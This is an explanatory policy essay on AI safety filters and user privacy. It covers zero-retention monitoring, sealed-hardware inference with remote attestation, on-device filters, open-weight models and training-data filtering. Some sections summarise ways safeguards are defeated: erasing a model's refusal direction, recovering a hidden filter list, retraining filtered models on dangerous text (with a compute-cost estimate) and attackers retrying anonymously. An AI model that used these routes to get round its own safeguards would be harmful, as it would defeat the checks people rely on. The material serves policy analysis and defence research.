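Some attacks are hard to recognise without stored conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gives the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question could be innocent, and a filter that keeps no record of a conversation after it ends can't connect them.

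Anthropic used this argument when it launched its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5. From 9 June 2026, it kept every prompt and answer on those models for 30 days, even for businesses used to having nothing stored (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*). *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models on those terms, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. Less than three months later, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention.

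Anthropic and OpenAI now both want to keep monitoring conversations without holding the data. In Anthropic's planned system, the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and the customer decides who reviews flagged activity. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, examines related conversations and sends the company a narrow safety signal without the text.

These designs suit attacks by an outsider who has stolen a customer's password, because the customer will want to catch him. They look weaker if the customer is the attacker and chooses the reviewer. If the signal contains no text, OpenAI's staff also can't check whether the alarm was false unless the customer shows them the conversation.

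Even when a customer has a zero-retention agreement, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material (CSAM), for manual review and reporting. According to Axios, OpenAI designed the new arrangement for businesses and developers, and it changes nothing for people on free or individual paid plans.

### Sealed hardware and remote attestation

Private inference is meant to keep conversations with a hosted model nearly as confidential as encrypted messages. Ideally, the server would compute on encrypted data without ever decrypting it, but Tech Policy Press notes that this is still too inefficient for large models. Companies instead decrypt the request inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the server that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the server's administrators.

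Remote attestation lets Ana check that the server works like this. When the server starts, its chip computes a cryptographic hash of the software it loads and signs the result with a key that the server's owner can't copy. Ana's phone compares the signed hash with a public log of approved software. If someone has added a line of code that saves her questions, the hash won't match and the phone won't send anything.

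Apple introduced the best-known system of this kind in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. As Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains, staff can't log in to the servers remotely, and the servers keep no general logs and delete the user's data after answering. An independent company relays each request to hide the phone's internet address from Apple's servers. Apple promised to publish every version of the software so that researchers could compare it with the public log of software used on the servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extending the system to Google's data centres and Nvidia chips, which makes Apple's guarantees depend on more companies' hardware.

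WhatsApp's Private Processing follows a similar pattern. In May 2026 Meta announced that it would use the system for Incognito Chat, a mode for text conversations with its AI assistant. According to PPC Land (2026), the phone first obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it belongs to a genuine user without identifying which one. The request goes through a relay run by the company Fastly, and the phone checks the server's software against a log kept by another company, Cloudflare. The phone encrypts the question only after this check, using a temporary key that it shares with the sealed environment.

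The protection is weaker than end-to-end encryption between two people, because it depends on the chips, the software and the relay company all working as promised. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in WhatsApp's system, eight of them serious. Meta fixed the serious ones before launch. Other researchers have repeatedly found ways into sealed hardware from several manufacturers.

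The public log has had problems too. According to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026), the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of it in May and found that 30 were still at their first entry and 10 had never been started. An outsider can't verify much with a log that nobody updates, though that doesn't mean Meta could read anyone's chats.

### A filter inside the sealed environment

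Private inference still allows filtering. Christakis and Swire explain that Meta runs safety classifiers next to the model inside the sealed environment, where both can read the conversation. If a classifier flags the conversation, Ana receives an encrypted refusal, and Meta's other systems never see her question, the score or the refusal. WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, said the assistant would steer users towards helpful information, then refuse, and eventually stop responding, according to KSL's *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*.

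Suppose a law required Meta to detect signs of child abuse in these chats and report them. Meta would have to change the sealed software so that it could send a conversation out. Meta would also have to identify the conversation's author, which the relay and the anonymous credential are meant to prevent. The protected channel would then contain software that could read any user's private conversation and report its author.

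This repeats the dispute over encrypted messaging, with the scanner on a sealed server instead of a phone. Ana could not remove the scanner, so the removability objection no longer applies, but the privacy objection again applies in full. A company could truthfully claim that the encryption was intact, as supporters of client-side scanning do, and users would have just as much reason to find that unsatisfactory.

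Christakis and Swire describe a possible difference between WhatsApp, which only carries Ana's message to Ben, and Meta AI, Meta's own product, which writes half of its conversation with Ana. This difference is a good reason to hold Meta responsible for what its model writes, and so to require an output filter, but a much weaker reason to make Meta read and report what Ana writes.

OpenAI may take on the problem voluntarily. It has said that it plans to encrypt ChatGPT messages on the user's device so that even its own staff can't read them. Under the plan, automated systems would still look for safety problems and escalate serious ones, such as threats to someone's life. If those systems can send a private conversation to a human reviewer, confidentiality depends on how often they flag harmless conversations by mistake and on whether OpenAI widens the list of problems it considers serious.

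### Blocking without reporting

A filter that only blocks avoids most of this conflict. Nobody learns what Ana asked, whether or not the filter was right. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes requires a provider to prevent certain outputs but not to report anyone, so a sealed service could in principle comply.

The arrangement gives up other kinds of protection, however. If a user describes plans for a shooting, the model can refuse to help and suggest a crisis line, but nobody at the company can ban the account or call the police. Christakis and Swire expect fewer referrals for this reason. They also point out that a company with no record of a conversation is harder to sue for ignoring it, which gives companies a commercial motive to seal their services that has little to do with users' privacy. (Plaintiffs could still argue that the company should have designed the filter better.)

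A sealed service that keeps no record of past sessions also helps attackers, who can start again with a clean history. The company therefore can't investigate someone who makes hundreds of attempts. Limits on anonymous credentials would slow attackers down, but the company still wouldn't see which trick worked. Attackers still can't take a copy of the filter away to study.

Wrongful blocks also become harder to find. The company can't read a sample of refusals to see whether the filter is blocking legitimate answers to nurses, so it has to rely on test questions and on users who report conversations.

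WhatsApp has a partial solution in another feature, Scam Alert, which runs on the user's phone. Meta collects only approximate totals of the warnings people saw and the warnings they dismissed. Sealed hardware combines the counts from many phones and adds random noise before Meta sees the result. If a filter's daily blocks rose from 5,000 to 9,000 after an update, noise of a few dozen would hide any one person's contribution but leave the jump visible. The company would know that something had changed, but not whether the cause was a new attack or a badly trained filter.

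Outsiders can't fully inspect a sealed filter either. WhatsApp's log covers the programs that run in the sealed environment, but PPC Land reports that the models and their standing instructions remain private. A researcher may be able to confirm that no conversation leaves the server, but not what the filter blocks. Users can still ask test questions, as researchers have done with Chinese chatbots.

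### Filters on a device the user owns

A small model can run entirely on a phone or laptop. If the filter runs there too and sends nothing out, it doesn't reveal the conversation to anyone. But the user then has a copy of the filter and can attack it in private, as people did with NeuralHash. Removing the filter may only require deleting a file on an ordinary computer, but on a locked-down phone it may require breaking the phone's security.

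Scam Alert differs from the scanners that critics fear about as much as an on-device classifier can. It is optional, it examines only messages from people who aren't in the user's contacts, and it warns the user without reporting anything automatically. Meta publishes the model's parameters so that researchers can check that it looks only for scams. Meta also records each version in a public log before any phone receives it. Phones download the model anonymously, so Meta can't send one person a special version.

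A government could require the same precautions in a compulsory filter, and they would help against secret repurposing, but it could hardly let users switch the filter off. The Internet Society argues that a detector people can turn off would probably be of little use to the police. A compulsory one needs deep access to the device so that the owner can't disable it, and someone has to be able to update it remotely. Both the access and the update mechanism are attractive to an attacker. This argument also applies to a filter that only blocks, although an attacker would have to add the reporting himself.

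The main current proposal for phones is British legislation, announced in September 2026, to block nude images on children's phones. Removal of the filter is less of a problem with children than with offenders, because many children won't know how to get around the operating system's controls, though some teenagers will.

American states have considered a similar rule for 3D printers. Washington's House Bill 2321 and California's Assembly Bill 2047, both introduced in early 2026, would require manufacturers to build in technology that detects and blocks firearm designs. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed a similar requirement that January.

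Supporters can cite as a precedent the photocopiers and picture-editing programs that, as Bhardwaj and colleagues mention, already look for common patterns on banknotes and refuse to reproduce them. But central banks put those patterns there for machines to recognise, and nobody who designs an illegal gun will add one. A printer would have to recognise a gun part by its shape, and many gun parts are tubes, springs and blocks. If one print job in 100,000 is a gun part, a detector that catches every gun part but wrongly stops one innocent job in 1,000 will stop about 100 innocent jobs for each gun part.

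The owner could also split a design into pieces, alter its shape or replace the printer's software, much of which is open source. A printer that checked designs against an online database would be harder to fool, but it would send somebody else information about everything its owner makes.

### Models that anyone can download

The removability objection is strongest for open-weight models. The developer may supply a filter, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. Keeping the filter's rules secret doesn't help much. In 2022 Javier Rando and colleagues recovered the hidden list of concepts that the safety filter for the image generator Stable Diffusion checked for.

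Refusal training is part of the model, so nobody can switch it off by deleting a program, but it is easy to remove. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models. They compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and found a single pattern associated with refusing. When they erased the pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing, with little effect on their other abilities. Removing it takes some technical skill, but a person who has that skill can publish the altered model for everyone else.

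A legal duty to attach a filter to an open model will therefore mainly affect people who would not have misused it. The EU's ban also covers open developers, and may push them to change what the model can do.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model has never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous, removing its refusals won't reveal that information. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removing text related to biological threats from some models' training data. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and could then use a classifier to choose which of those to discard. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

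The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on tests about the dangerous topics and equally well on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier kinds of tamper protection.

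It is worth working out what such an attack costs. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the attack needs about

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (3 \times 10^8) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. A single modern data-centre chip could do that in around nine hours, for less than the price of a good dinner. The protection therefore can't come from the cost of computing. It comes from the difficulty of collecting hundreds of millions of tokens of relevant text, which a hobbyist may not manage but a government laboratory probably could.

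When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in a filtered model's prompt, as a search tool might, the model could use it. This is a more basic weakness of the method, because scientific papers can supply what was left out of training, and developers who release a filtered model can't control which papers someone connects it to.

Later work suggests that filtering can improve. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This did less damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep. Filtering also worked better on larger models, and their largest filtered models were as poor at medicine as models trained with about 7,000 times less computation. This is encouraging for developers of much bigger models,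 though a large model may also be better at working out what it was never taught.

Leaving data out also causes wrongful blocks. A company that hosts its model can loosen the filter for a vaccine laboratory, but the developer of an open model can't restore missing knowledge for approved users only. Stability AI had a related problem in 2022, when it filtered adult images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. The filter was so strict that it also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and the company relaxed it for version 2.1 a few weeks later.

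The approach looks less promising for sexual images than for weapons. Nude pictures are easy to find, and a small add-on file trained on a modest number of examples can let an image generator depict a new subject. Removing every abuse image from the training data isn't enough either, because a generator trained on pictures of children and pictures of naked adults may be able to combine the two.

### Whether filters push misuse elsewhere

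Critics of mandatory filters argue that people who want forbidden material will move to unfiltered models, leaving honest users with the refusals. Some offenders do use such models. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month, and that offenders could download all the software they needed and run it offline. But this doesn't show that filters made them switch. They may have preferred a private tool from the beginning because it leaves no record with a company.

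The Grok episode is better evidence for the other side. Free image generators and nudification apps had been available for years, yet X users had Grok produce an estimated three million sexualised images within days. Apparently a great many people will misuse a tool in front of them but won't go looking for one. Researchers would still need to know what those users did after X restricted Grok, which nobody seems to have measured.

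A filter can also be worthwhile even if it displaces some abuse. If a share $s$ of would-be abusers switch to an unfiltered model and each then does $k$ times as much harm as before, the remaining harm is $sk$ times the original amount. If a fifth switch and each makes three times as many pictures, total harm still falls by 40%. It rises only if $sk$ is greater than 1, for instance if half switch and each does more than twice as much harm.

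For weapons and hacking, much depends on how capable the unfiltered model is. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it. In biology and cybersecurity, that version did worse than o3, which OpenAI then offered only as a hosted service, so an attacker who switched to the open model at that time would have got worse help. This gap in capability gives protection only until someone releases an open model good enough for the attack. It gives none against sexual images, because open generators already make convincing ones.

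Attackers can also stay with hosted models and switch to a company with weaker filters. FAR.AI found that some leading models are far easier to jailbreak than others, which suggests that switching would often be the easier option. A legal requirement may reduce this switching by raising standards at careless companies, while careful companies have already paid for their filters.

In the clearest documented case of customers rejecting a safeguard, honest businesses rejected Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. Anthropic had expected the rule to be a commercial risk, especially if its competitors didn't adopt one. But the customers objected to the stored records, so their reaction is little evidence of how they would respond to a filter that kept none.
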